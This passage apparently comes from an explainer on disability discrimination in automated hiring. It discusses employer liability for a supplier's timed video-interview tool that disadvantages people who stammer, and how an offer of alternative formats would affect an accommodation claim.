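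The company could not defend itself under Article 5 by blaming the supplier. It could ask the supplier for the transcript, the sub-scores and any tests on people who stammer, and perhaps recover part of the compensation under their contract.

The result could change if the invitation email had also said, "If you need a different format for any part of this process, write to this address by Friday and a member of our team will arrange it." An applicant who ignored that sentence and recorded the answers would have a weak claim for failure to accommodate. They could still argue that the ninety-second limit disadvantages people who stammer, but the company could reply that it had offered an alternative to anyone who needed one.
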